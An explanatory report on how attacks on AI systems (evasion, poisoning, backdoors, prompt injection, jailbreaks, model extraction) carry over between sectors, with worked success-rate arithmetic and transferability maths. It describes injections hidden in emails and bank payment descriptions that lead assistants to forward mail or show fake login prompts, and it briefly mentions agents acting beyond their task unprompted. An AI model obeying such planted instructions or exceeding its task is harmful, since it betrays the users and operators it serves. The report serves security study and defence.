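# Do attacks on AI systems in one sector carry over to others?

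## How deployed AI systems are attacked

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it fail, misbehave or leak information. For example, an attacker can put a few black and white stickers on a road sign so that a passing car's image model no longer recognises it, although any driver would. An attacker can also hide instructions in a document so that when an office worker asks an AI assistant for a summary, the assistant sends the worker's files to a stranger.

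In both cases, the attacker exploits how the model turns an input into an output, and does not need to break into a computer in the usual sense. A training procedure extracts the model's rules from many examples, rather than developers writing them by hand. These rules can work well on ordinary inputs and very badly on inputs designed to defeat them.

Hospitals, banks, carmakers and employers all use AI systems. Researchers have tested attacks in depth on only some of these systems, so people assessing the risk in one sector often rely on findings from another. How far those findings apply depends a good deal on the type of attack.

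Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the current version of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s common vocabulary for the field in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They separate predictive AI, which sorts or scores inputs (for example, to detect fraudulent payments), from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Predictive systems still made up the majority of industrial applications when they wrote, though chatbots attract most public attention.

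### The main kinds of attack

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers call the use of such inputs evasion. In the standard definition, the attacker starts with an input *x* whose correct label is *y* and looks for an altered input *x′* that the classifier *f* mislabels, so that *f(x′) ≠ y*, while the distance between *x* and *x′* stays below a small limit, *ε*. An attacker who can inspect the model calculates how a small change in each part of the input would affect the model's error, shifts every part in the direction that increases the error, brings the result back within the limit if it has gone over, and repeats. With a photograph, a person may see no difference. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates evasion in banking with a fraudulent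 payment that passes as legitimate once its amount changes from 100 to 101 euros.

Evasion can also be much cruder. ID.me, a face recognition service that several US state agencies used to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020, including with masks and pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues count these attempts as evasion too.

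*Poisoning* corrupts the data that a model learns from or later draws on. Some industrial plants, for example, use models to detect cyberattacks on their machinery, and engineers retrain these detectors on fresh sensor readings because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. An attacker who can falsify the readings during retraining may teach the detector to treat a later attack as normal. A *backdoor* is a form of poisoning that leaves the model behaving normally unless its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Researchers have planted backdoors triggered by sunglasses or earrings in face recognition systems.

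In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in text or images to make a language model follow them. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on through the same channel, so an attacker who controls some of the material can add instructions. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands typed into an ordinary form. Prompt injection is *indirect* when the instructions are in outside material that the model reads. For example, an email assistant might open a message that tells it to forward certain emails to the attacker or to send the same message to everyone in the user's address book.

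In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and tries to get past restrictions that the developer or operator has placed on the model. For example, a customer might talk a retailer's chatbot into writing something the retailer has forbidden. An indirect injection, by contrast, usually harms the person the assistant is working for.

Other attacks steal the model itself or information about its training data. In *model extraction*, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy that performs about as well, which is a concern for cloud companies that sell access to their models. *Membership inference* reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. If the data came from a study of people with a rare disease, knowing that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Generative models can also repeat their training data. Researchers have recovered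 fragments of New York Times articles by giving a language model one sentence and letting it continue.

AI systems can go wrong without being attacked. An *agent*, a language model that can act through tools, for example by sending email or making payments, may exceed its task with no outsider involved. NIST and two other US agencies made this distinction in October 2026 guidance on incidents with agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies use the term "control incident" only for significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed, and they count actions that result from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed.

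### What the attacker knows and can do

A *threat model* describes what the attacker knows, can change and wants. For example, suppose a lender uses a model to score loan applications. An applicant can alter some of the answers on one form and sees only an approval or a refusal. A company that supplies the lender with data could alter thousands of past records but may never see a decision. An engineer at the lender can read the model itself. Each might want a bad loan to go through, but the lender would learn rather little about what the applicant could achieve from an experiment that shows what the engineer could achieve.

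Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about it, including its internal parameters and training data. This is a very strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to study the worst case. A *black-box* attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. Numerical scores help this attacker much more than yes-or-no answers do, because they show whether a small change to the input helped. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier, according to Vassilev and colleagues, though a service that monitors its traffic may well notice that many. *Grey-box* attacks fall in between. In finance, health care and cybersecurity, for example, the attacker might know which features the engineers compute from the raw records but not know the model that uses them.

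Assumptions about how much the attacker knows about the model vary by field. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025) built a dataset of published attacks as part of *FRAME*, a tool that ranks the threats to a given AI system, and found that 52% of the attacks were white-box. The white-box share was about 55% for images and speech. About 55% of attacks in language and cybersecurity were black-box, as were 60% in computer networks. A high success rate in image research may therefore be partly due to a better-informed attacker, as well as to a weaker model.

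An attacker without access to the target can still use white-box methods by building a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the target. The attacker trains the surrogate on data similar to the target's, or on the target's answers to a set of queries. They then craft inputs that fool the surrogate and send them to the target. Shapira and colleagues describe one such threat to an online marketplace, in which the attacker trains a surrogate of the marketplace's review-ranking model on the site's public reviews, then writes reviews that the surrogate scores highly.

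Surrogates are useful because an attack made for one system sometimes carries over, meaning that it works on another. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Boundaries*, attribute this to the similar decision boundaries that different models tend to learn, particularly from similar data. An input that crosses the boundary in one model then often crosses it in the other. Attackers can also use surrogates for language models, by developing a jailbreak on a model whose parameters are public and trying it on a closed commercial one.

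Real attackers do not always use the optimisation methods common in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation methods.

### Counting successes

The usual measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Studies differ in what they count as an attempt.

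Suppose that one team tests an AI assistant in a hospital and reports a success rate of 12%, while another team tests an assistant in a bank and reports 40%. The bank appears to have by far the bigger problem. Now suppose that both teams gave the attacker ten tasks to disrupt and ten tries at each. The hospital team divided the number of successful tries by all 100 tries. The bank team counted the tasks that the attacker had disrupted at least once. The full (invented) results could look like this:

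| | Hospital assistant | Bank assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tries, out of 100 | 12 | 4 |
| Tasks disrupted at least once, out of 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Success rate over all tries | 12% | 4% |
| Success rate over tasks | 80% | 40% |

The hospital's assistant is the weaker of the two by either measure. The reported figures of 12% and 40% made it look stronger only because they came from different rows.

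The rate over tasks also grows with the number of tries the attacker makes. If each try independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% for ten tries and 88% for twenty, even though the system is the same. A rate over tasks therefore means little unless the researchers also state the number of tries. Which of the two rates is more useful depends on the threat model. Somebody who can send the same poisoned email a thousand times needs only one success, whereas a fraudster whose first failure alerts an investigator may get a single try.

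The choice of denominator can also make a success rate misleading in less obvious ways. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the success rate as the number of adversarial examples that the model gets wrong, divided by the number generated. If a model already makes mistakes on 10% of unaltered inputs, and the researchers do not remove those inputs beforehand, an attack that does nothing will score about 10%. For attacks that go through a surrogate, the same review defines a separate transfer rate, whose denominator includes only the examples that fooled the surrogate. If an attacker starts with 1,000 inputs, fools the surrogate with 600 of them and then fools the target with 300 of those, the transfer rate is 50%, but the attack succeeded on only 30% of the original inputs.

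Attacks can also differ in their goal. It is easier to make an image model give any wrong answer than to make it give a particular one, and a study may count either as success. When a system has only two possible answers, such as approving or refusing a loan, the two goals are the same. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about research on defences, call the results of different papers "routinely incomparable" because their assumptions and methods differ. Comparisons between sectors have the same problem.

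### Where the research is

Research on attacks against machine learning is plentiful but very unevenly distributed across fields. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,000 references on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. In the dataset that Shapira and colleagues assembled from leading conferences and journals since 2010, computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%, which leaves less than a quarter for everything else. In the years of its fastest growth, up to a peak in 2021, vision research produced about ten times as many papers as language research.

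These percentages are approximate, because Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract the details from each paper, and its average accuracy score was 0.8 on the 50 records they checked by hand. Their categories are also mostly techniques rather than sectors. A paper on medical scans and a paper on road signs could both fall under computer vision, so the count cannot show how much work exists on medicine or on driving. It probably also understates current work on chatbots and agents, since the attacks it tracks mostly originated in work on predictive AI.

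A count closer to the business of banks, insurers and hospitals comes from the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, which covers tabular data, meaning records in rows and columns. They found 53 studies that proposed new attacks on models of this kind:

| Application that the study addresses | Studies |
|---|---|
| Tabular data in general | 24 |
| Cybersecurity | 19 |
| Finance | 5 |
| Other (such as connected devices, online advertising and access control) | 5 |

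Health care has no row of its own, though the review's introduction lists it among the high-stakes industries that depend on tabular data. The reviewers sorted papers by how their authors presented them, so some of the 24 general studies may well have used medical or lending records. Their database search also required the phrase "tabular data", which a paper in a medical journal might not use. Still, five studies is a small number for finance, which has run automated fraud checks and credit scoring for years.

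Finance has a survey literature, but *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in it. Security research for the financial industry mostly treats AI as a tool for catching attackers, and less often as a target. General research on attacking AI tends to leave out features specific to finance, such as accounts that must remain plausible and models that firms retrain continuously.

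Researchers generally organise the field by type of attack, which makes such gaps easy to miss. Wang and colleagues' list of earlier surveys has 46 entries, 35 of which they label as general. The others cover areas such as computer vision, language, graphs or recommendation systems, and none is specifically about medicine, banking or driving. Overviews of the field also focus more on attacks than on defences. Of the 16 examined in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026), 11 cite more attack papers than defence papers.

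A hospital that wants to know whether somebody could manipulate its triage model will find many papers on image classifiers, a fair number on malware and network intrusion, and very few on systems like its own. It can commission its own tests, which takes money and expertise, or extrapolate from the sectors that researchers have already studied.

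## What it means for an attack to carry over to another sector

People who write that attacks "transfer" may mean any of three things, and a hospital that extrapolates from other sectors has to decide which it expects. The narrowest claim is that a *finished attack*, such as a particular sticker or sentence, works unchanged on another system. A broader claim is that the *attack method* works, so an attacker can repeat the procedure on the new system to produce a new sticker or sentence that works there. The broadest is that the new system has the same *kind of weakness*, whether or not anyone yet knows how to exploit it. A finished attack that works elsewhere is normally good evidence for the two broader claims, but evidence for a broader claim is only weak evidence for a narrower one.

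### Stickers, scans and bank transfers

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) computed a pattern of black and white stickers for a stop sign to fool a model that classifies US road signs. The model mistook the sign for a speed limit sign in every photograph taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. The researchers then repeated the procedure on a model trained mainly on German signs, and the new stickers worked in 80% of the fixed positions and 87.5% of the frames. The same method made a model that classifies everyday objects mistake a microwave for a phone in 90% of photographs and a coffee mug for a cash machine in 71.4%. The method therefore did not depend on road signs, although the researchers had full access to the model each time.

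The original stickers did much worse against *object detectors*, models that have to find each object in a scene before they label it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran pictures and videos from the group that made the stickers through two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. In the original tests, the researchers had cropped each picture to the sign before the model received it, so the pattern probably always arrived at much the same size and position. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign, and that box is less accurate. Because a car needs a detector, the finished attack failed to carry over even within its own sector.

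A *universal perturbation* is one fixed alteration that fools a model on many different inputs, such as a faint pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. The method comes from research on everyday photographs. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, reran it on seven model designs for each of three kinds of medical image. An almost invisible pattern changed the model's answer for between about 50% and 95% of images, depending on the design and the kind of image. They also took patterns computed for one design and tried them on the others:

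| Kind of image | Answers changed by a pattern made for another design (average) | Answers changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | about 45% | 5–17% |
| Chest X-rays | about 10% | 2–7% |
| Retinal scans | about 2% | about 1% |

Only the skin pattern carried over to any useful degree, even though the other models did the same task and were trained on the same images.

The difference was even larger in a recent test of guard models, which screen what users send to a chatbot. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes a method for making images that cause a guard model to flag harmless content. The method succeeded 75.6–85.9% of the time on each of four guard models, but images made for one model succeeded only 0.7–3.7% of the time on the others. Some attackers would prefer this, such as a company that wants to disrupt a competitor's service without disrupting its own.

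With language models, the finished attack is a piece of text. Blue41, a security company, tested a European bank's AI assistant by sending a customer a transfer of a few cents with instructions hidden in the description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it displayed a fake request to log in again. The bank had filters against crude injections, so the testers had made the instructions resemble ordinary payment data. That text would look out of place in a hospital's referral letters.

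Testers at another security company had to adapt their attack to move it between two inputs of the same assistant. In Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026), they first used an uploaded invoice to make a bank's chatbot run their code in the customer's browser. They then moved the attack to payment references, which allow only 140 characters from a restricted set, so they rewrote it and split it across two payments. Even then, their demonstration repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own question.

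The kind of weakness probably carries over much further. Blue41 lists support messages, uploaded documents and emails among the other places where outsiders' text can reach an assistant. The company sells monitoring for such assistants, so it has an interest in the problem being widespread. But the weakness arises because assistants receive instructions and material through a single channel, as Vassilev and colleagues describe, and that is not specific to banking.

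### Why "sector" is missing from the usual classification

Wang and colleagues classify transferable attacks along six axes, according to how the new target differs from the original one.

| Axis | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | The input | One perturbation fools a model on most images in a dataset |
| Domain | The dataset | An attack made with everyday photographs fools a model that identifies flowers |
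| Model | The model's design or parameters | An attack made on a surrogate fools a closed commercial service |
| Modality | The type of data | An attack made with an image model fools a video model |
| Task | What the model does | An attack made for image classification fools an object detector |
| Hardware | The physical device | Measurements from the attacker's own chip help to extract a secret key from someone else's |

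Sector is not one of the paper's categories. "Domain" sounds closest, but the paper mainly defines a cross-domain attack as one made on one dataset that still works on another dataset for the same task. It later widens the term to include an application area or context, though most of its examples are still datasets.

Other papers use "cross-domain" differently. In *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation* (2023), it also means a change of dataset, while *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) treats datasets separately and uses "cross-domain" only for changes in both the task and the meaning of the images. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists only transfer across models, tasks and datasets. A paper that reports cross-domain transfer may therefore not have tested transfer between sectors, such as from banking to healthcare.

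The axes also don't specify whether a finished attack carried over or only the technique for making it. Wang and colleagues count a universal perturbation as cross-instance because the same finished pattern works on many images. But their definition of a cross-task attack includes reusing a technique, so it would cover a new attack made with an old method.

Moving an attack to another sector usually changes several things at once. An attack moved from road signs to chest X-rays faces different images, a different dataset, a different model and a different task. Experiments that change one of these at a time may therefore overestimate the attacker's chances. Even a single change can matter a lot. *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack* found it much harder to carry an attack to a new dataset than to a new model design.

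Some moves between sectors change very little, though. A bank and an insurer may rent the same language model to summarise customers' letters, and they may have more in common with each other than with their own competitors. The factors that do tend to change with the sector, such as who can send text to the system, who checks its output and who could make money from a mistake, are outside the six axes.

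### Five premises

Suppose a study shows that hidden instructions in emails can hijack an AI office assistant, and an insurer wants to know whether the same could happen to the assistant that handles its claims. This report uses its own list of five conditions that must all hold for an attack shown in one sector to succeed in another.

1. **Systems in B have the weakness.** The insurer's assistant also follows instructions that it finds in documents.
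2. **The attacker can reach their input.** Claimants can send in documents that the assistant reads.
3. **The attacker can make the necessary change there.** The claims form accepts free text, for example, and not just dates and amounts.
4. **The rest of the product does not absorb the attack.** No filter, spending limit or claims handler stops the payment.
5. **Someone gains by it.** A fraudster can collect the money and thinks it worth the risk.

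A study that finds only the same kind of weakness in B supports the first premise and leaves the other four open.

The first four premises determine whether an attack would work if somebody tried it. Suppose that, of 1,000 AI assistants used by insurers, 90% have the weakness, outsiders can reach the input of half of those, and so on. All the numbers in this table are invented. Each probability applies only to the assistants left over from the row above, so the calculation does not assume that the premises are independent.

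| Premise | Probability, fixed attack | Assistants left | Probability, adapting attacker | Assistants left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the weakness | 0.9 | 900 | 0.9 | 900 |
| Attacker can reach the input | 0.5 | 450 | 0.5 | 450 |
| Necessary change is possible | 0.4 | 180 | 0.8 | 360 |
| Product does not absorb it | 0.3 | 54 | 0.6 | 216 |

The estimated chance that the fixed attack succeeds is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.054, or 5.4%. Somebody who had read only that 90% of these assistants have the weakness would expect a much higher success rate. More research on the weakness would barely change the estimate, since raising 0.9 to 1 gives only 6%. The insurer would learn more by checking its claims form and payment controls.

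Attackers do not stick to a fixed attack. If one version does not fit the form, they can write another, and if a filter catches that, they can try different wording. In the right-hand columns, adaptation doubles the two later probabilities, which quadruples the result to 21.6%.

The history of the stop signs supports the objection. Two months after Lu and colleagues published their negative result, the *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (2017) described new stickers that hid a stop sign from YOLO until the camera was close. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) gave the full account in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. They had changed the calculation to lower the detector's highest confidence in a stop sign anywhere in the picture, and had simulated signs at different positions, sizes and angles. The new stickers hid the sign in 85% of video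 frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A poster version, also made for YOLO, fooled Faster R-CNN without any changes in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors. Lu and colleagues had been careful not to claim that detectors were immune, and had included the word "currently" in their title.

Attackers can also raise the transfer rate by putting more work into training a surrogate to imitate the target's answers, according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). If they train the surrogate on their own data instead, transfer depends partly on luck.

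More effort does not always help an attacker, however. If an assistant reads no text from outsiders, better wording will not get an attacker in. Repeated attempts do not turn 5.4% into near certainty either, because the figure is a share of products, not a chance per attempt, and repetition does not help against a product with no way in. Defenders also adapt. The bank that Positive Security tested fixed its chatbot two days after the report. Such an estimate therefore holds only for a given date and a given amount of effort by the attacker.

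The fifth premise is harder to express as a fixed probability because it depends on the other four. More fraudsters will try an attack that works on 216 of every 1,000 assistants than one that works on 54.

### Carrying over and failing together

Two systems can also fail together because they share a part. Suppose someone tampers with a language model that a hospital and a bank both rent from one supplier, and both of their assistants start to misbehave. The attacker has made a single attack on the shared model, even though it looks like an attack that has carried over from one sector to another.

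Wang and colleagues include some attacks of this sort in their survey, such as attacks on pretrained models that other developers build on and attacks on the image-resizing code that runs before a model. That makes sense in a catalogue of ways to reach many targets, but it can mislead someone predicting what will happen in a third sector. If the cause is a shared part, an organisation in that sector can check whether it uses the part and replace it if so. If separately built systems fail in the same way, the cause more likely lies in how such models work, and changing supplier may not help. Shared parts also weaken the evidence, since ten products that fail because they run on the same model are closer to one observation than to ten.

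One way to separate the two explanations is to remove the shared part and repeat the attack. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) describes a similar test. Developers of medical image models often start with a model trained on everyday photographs and then adjust it with medical images. The researchers had access to such models but computed universal perturbations against them using only everyday photographs. With one widely used design, these perturbations changed the model's answer for about 80% of skin photographs and 50% of chest X-rays. Training the same design from scratch on medical images alone weakened the attack but did not eliminate it. The shared starting point seems to explain part of the weakness, and something more general seems to explain the rest.

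### Extrapolation as a problem of inference

Toxicologists face a similar problem when they apply results from animals to people, as do economists when they apply results from one country to another. The extent to which an effect holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes is usually called *external validity*. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright asks how evidence that a policy worked in good studies can support the prediction that it will work elsewhere.

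*What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021) treats extrapolation from one population to another as an argument. The argument starts with an effect measured in population A and uses assumptions about how A and B are alike to reach a conclusion about B. Those assumptions need evidence too. The five premises above are assumptions of this kind, and how much they must establish depends on the conclusion. A bank might ask whether prompt injection can work on its assistant at all, whether it works about as often as in a published study, or exactly how often it works given the differences between the bank's assistant and the systems studied. An exact figure generally needs the strongest assumptions.

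Economists sometimes correct for a known difference by reweighting the original result. In another invented example, an injection succeeds on 40% of assistants without a filter and 5% of those with one. If 80% of assistants in sector A have no filter, the average success rate there is 33%. If only 20% in sector B have no filter, the corrected estimate for B is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%.

This works only if filters do the same job in both sectors. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives the example of extra lessons, which may help pupils in one place but hurt them in another, where classmates look down on those who need them. Similarly, a filter developed on office email might miss instructions in medical notes. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) presents a formal procedure for such problems. It starts from a diagram of causes that marks where two populations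 may differ, and determines whether the result from A, combined with observations of B, is enough to work out the effect in B. Drawing the diagram still requires enough knowledge of both populations.

To confirm that B is similar enough to A, researchers may have to learn so much about B that they no longer need the study of A. This difficulty is known as the *extrapolator's circle*. For example, if a bank attacks its own assistant to find out whether a hospital study applies to it, the bank learns directly whether the attack works and no longer needs the hospital study.

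*Models and mechanisms*, a paper on animal experiments, proposes comparative process tracing as a way round this. As Khosrowi explains it, researchers work out the mechanism in A and then compare A with B only at the late stages that any effect must pass through. The standard example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that causes cancer in some animals. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, so researchers could not simply blame the poison. For an AI assistant that can make payments, one such stage is payment approval, and the bank can find out who approves payments without attacking anything.

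The comparison with toxicology has limits because attackers, unlike aflatoxin, can change their approach when blocked. An attacker who cannot get a payment approved may steal customer data instead, so checking the approval stage cannot show that the whole assistant is safe. Khosrowi also doubts that process tracing helps much with predicting effects that nobody has yet observed in B, at least with the statistical evidence economists prefer, and most questions about AI attacks concern such effects. However, a bank can attack a test copy of its assistant without harming customers, whereas a toxicologist cannot deliberately poison people to study the effects. For organisations able to run such tests, findings from other sectors are mainly useful for deciding what to try first.

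## Image attacks that work across fields

Researchers understand fairly well when an image altered to fool a surrogate model will also fool the target. They have also tried such attacks across fields, for example by using paintings or everyday photographs to prepare an attack on a model that reads medical scans. Some reported success rates of 80% or even 99%, but the attacker in those experiments usually had something an outsider would not, such as the medical model itself.

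### Why an alteration made on one model can fool another

A model's *loss* measures how wrong its answer is for a given input. The *gradient* of the loss has one number for each part of the input, such as each pixel, and gives the rate at which the loss rises as that part increases. An attacker can use the target's gradient to decide which way to change each pixel. If they don't have it, they can use a surrogate model's gradient instead, and the changes will raise the target's loss to the extent that the two gradients point the same way.

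Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put this into an equation. Write *g* for the target's gradient, *s* for the surrogate's, and *δ* for the alteration, whose total length may not exceed a budget *ε*. For a small alteration, the target's loss rises by about

*δ · g*,

which means multiplying each entry of *δ* by the matching entry of *g* and adding up the results. The attacker cannot see *g*, so they choose the alteration that does most harm to the surrogate. That is a step of length *ε* in the direction of *s*:

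*δ = ε s / ‖s‖*,

where *‖s‖* is the length of *s*. Substituting this into the first expression gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ *ε (s · g) / ‖s‖ = ε ‖g‖ cos θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the two gradients. The damage is therefore the budget, times the size of the target's gradient, times the cosine of the angle. A cosine is never more than 1, so an attacker with full access to the target, for whom *s = g*, does the greatest possible damage, *ε ‖g‖*.

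Suppose an image has two pixels. The target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the budget is 0.1.

| Gradient the attacker uses | Alteration | Cosine | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), the target's own | (0.06, 0.08) | 1 | 0.50 |
| (4, 3) | (0.08, 0.06) | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| (4, −3) | (0.08, −0.06) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | (−0.06, −0.08) | −1 | −0.50 |

An outsider using a surrogate with gradient (4, 3) does 96% of the damage that full access would allow. With (4, −3), the change to the first pixel raises the loss and the change to the second lowers it by the same amount. With (−3, −4), the attack makes the target more certain of the right answer.

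Researchers usually compare an attack with random noise of the same strength, and the equation explains why noise normally has much less effect. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 entries, and in that many dimensions the cosine between a random direction and any given gradient is typically only about 0.003.

The size of the target's gradient matters whichever surrogate the attacker uses. If the target's gradient were (0.3, 0.4), even an attacker with full access could raise the loss by only 0.05. In tests on handwritten eights and nines, Demontis and colleagues trained a simpler and a more complex version of several types of model. Within each type, the simpler version had smaller gradients and resisted attack better. The angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the target, but if model B has the larger gradient, an attack built on model A may do more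 damage to B than one built on B does to A.

The equation takes the surrogate's gradient as given, although it depends partly on which images the attacker happened to train the surrogate on. To capture this, the researchers add a third factor, the variability of the loss. They imagine training many surrogates on different samples of the same kind of data, and take the variance of the loss *ℓ* at one attack point across all of them:

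*V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²*.

Suppose an attacker trains five surrogates like this and tries an altered image on each. If the loss is 2 on all five, the variance is 0. If the loss is 10 on one surrogate and 0 on the other four, the average is still 2 but the variance is 16. In the second case, the image exploits a quirk of one surrogate and will probably do nothing to the target. Simpler models tend to vary less from sample to sample, so they often make better surrogates. Experiments on digits, Android malware and faces supported the analysis for both poisoning and evasion.

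The equation approximates the loss as a straight line, which works for small alterations or smooth models. The model's answer changes only if the loss rises enough. The equation also assumes the attacker can adjust every part of the input freely, which is much more realistic for pixels than for loan records or network traffic.

Most image experiments also set the budget differently, by limiting the change to each pixel. The attacker then moves every pixel by the full *ε*, and only the signs of the surrogate's gradient matter. In the two-pixel example, the surrogate (4, 3) has both signs right, so the attack does as much damage as it would with full access, 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7. The surrogate (4, −3) has one sign wrong, so the attack slightly helps the target, since 0.1 × (3 − 4) = −0.1.

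### Paintings, comics and chest X-rays

A much-quoted 2019 result suggests that fields hardly matter. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer and colleagues trained a *generator*, a network that slightly alters any picture it is given, until its altered pictures fooled a fixed classifier. They trained it on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays. They then used it to alter everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection on which developers commonly train image classifiers, and reported fooling classifiers of these photographs up to about 99% of the time.

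The 99% figure depends on which classifier the generator trained against, which in those tests was also an ImageNet classifier. For example, a generator trained with paintings against a design called VGG-16 changed 99.0% of the answers of VGG-19, a close relative, and 47.9% of those of ResNet-152, a more distant design. All three classify the same kind of photograph, and only the attacker's pictures came from another field. This still helps an attacker who lacks the victim's kind of pictures, but the tests don't show whether an attack on a medical model would work on a model in another field.

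In one set of tests, researchers trained generators against ChexNet, a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays, and tried them on three ImageNet classifiers. The generators could change each pixel by at most 10 levels out of 255.

| Pictures used to train the generator against ChexNet | VGG-19 answers changed | ResNet-50 answers changed | DenseNet-121 answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 47% | 32% | 29% |
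| Comics | 48% | 34% | 32% |
| Chest X-rays | 41% | 22% | 21% |
| None (random noise) | 24% | 18% | 17% |

Here the attack beat noise even though both the model and its task changed. But when the images were also medical, it beat noise by only about 4 percentage points on two of the three classifiers. ChexNet is a DenseNet-121, yet the DenseNet-121 trained on photographs was the hardest of the three to fool, so sharing a design gave the attacker no obvious advantage.

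Naseer and colleagues report higher rates for these generators in their conclusion, about 88% and 72%. Those rates come from tests that let each pixel change by up to 32 levels, and noise of that size alone changed 40% to 61% of answers. The attack also went from medical images to everyday photographs, whereas a hospital would worry about the reverse.

### Everyday photographs against medical models

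Minagi and colleagues tested the opposite direction in 2022 by computing universal perturbations against medical classifiers using only everyday photographs. They used 100,000 photographs from either ImageNet, on which the models had been pretrained, or a separate collection called Open Images. The choice of collection made little difference for skin photographs and chest X-rays. For retinal scans, the ImageNet pattern changed about 60% of answers and the Open Images pattern about 40%.

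Their result for chest X-rays is worse than it looks. The perturbation made the model call most X-rays normal, so the model missed most of the pneumonia. This changed only about half of the answers because the other half of the X-rays were normal anyway.

The researchers could also choose in advance which wrong answer a model would give. A pattern made from ImageNet photographs caused Inception V3, a common design, to label 97% of skin photographs as melanoma, compared with 15% under random noise. On VGG-16, the same procedure produced a rate of only 11%, barely higher than with noise.

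Training the models from scratch weakened the attack, but how much it helped varied by specialty. For these tests the researchers allowed perturbations twice as strong as before:

| Images used to compute the perturbation | Skin photographs | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 93% | 75% | 46% |
| Everyday photographs | 50% | 75% | 22% |
| None (random noise) | 7% | 10% | 0.4% |

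*Share of answers changed, for models trained from scratch.*

On retinal scans, attacks made with everyday photographs worked as well as attacks made with medical ones. The model was never trained on everyday photographs, so shared pretraining cannot explain the result.

In this study, the attacker's pictures were again the only part that came from outside medicine. The researchers had access to the medical models, so the attack didn't have to carry over from one model to another. They argue that it is modest to assume an attacker would have this access, because developers often publish medical models and an attacker can guess much about a model that started from a public one. That assumption holds for only some hospitals.

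Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, had assumed the reverse for the same three tasks. Their attacker cannot open the model but can send it images and read its confidence scores, and has between 200 and 1,000 medical images. The method makes a random change to the pattern, keeps the change if it lowers the model's average confidence in its original answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. Most of the resulting patterns succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time.

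That attack tests one or two versions of the pattern on every image at each step, so with 1,000 skin photographs it sends the model between 5 and 10 million images in total. A hospital that monitored its system at all would probably notice. The two studies show that an attacker can succeed without medical images or without access to the model's internals, but neither shows that an attack can succeed when the attacker lacks both.

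### What shared pretraining contributes

*Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) examines an attacker who can neither access the target model nor query it. The attacker trains a surrogate model on medical images and uses it to compute an alteration for each image. The researchers tested this separately on photographs of the retina, chest X-rays and slides of lymph node tissue, using two model designs. They kept the alterations small enough to look subtle. Randomly shuffling an alteration's pixels produced a change that hardly affected the models, so the damage came from the pattern.

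They measured the damage by the target's *AUC*. For a model that looks for one disease, this is the chance that it scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the attack has made the model rank healthy images above diseased ones more often than not.

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node tissue |
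|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, pretrained target | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack, target trained from scratch | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
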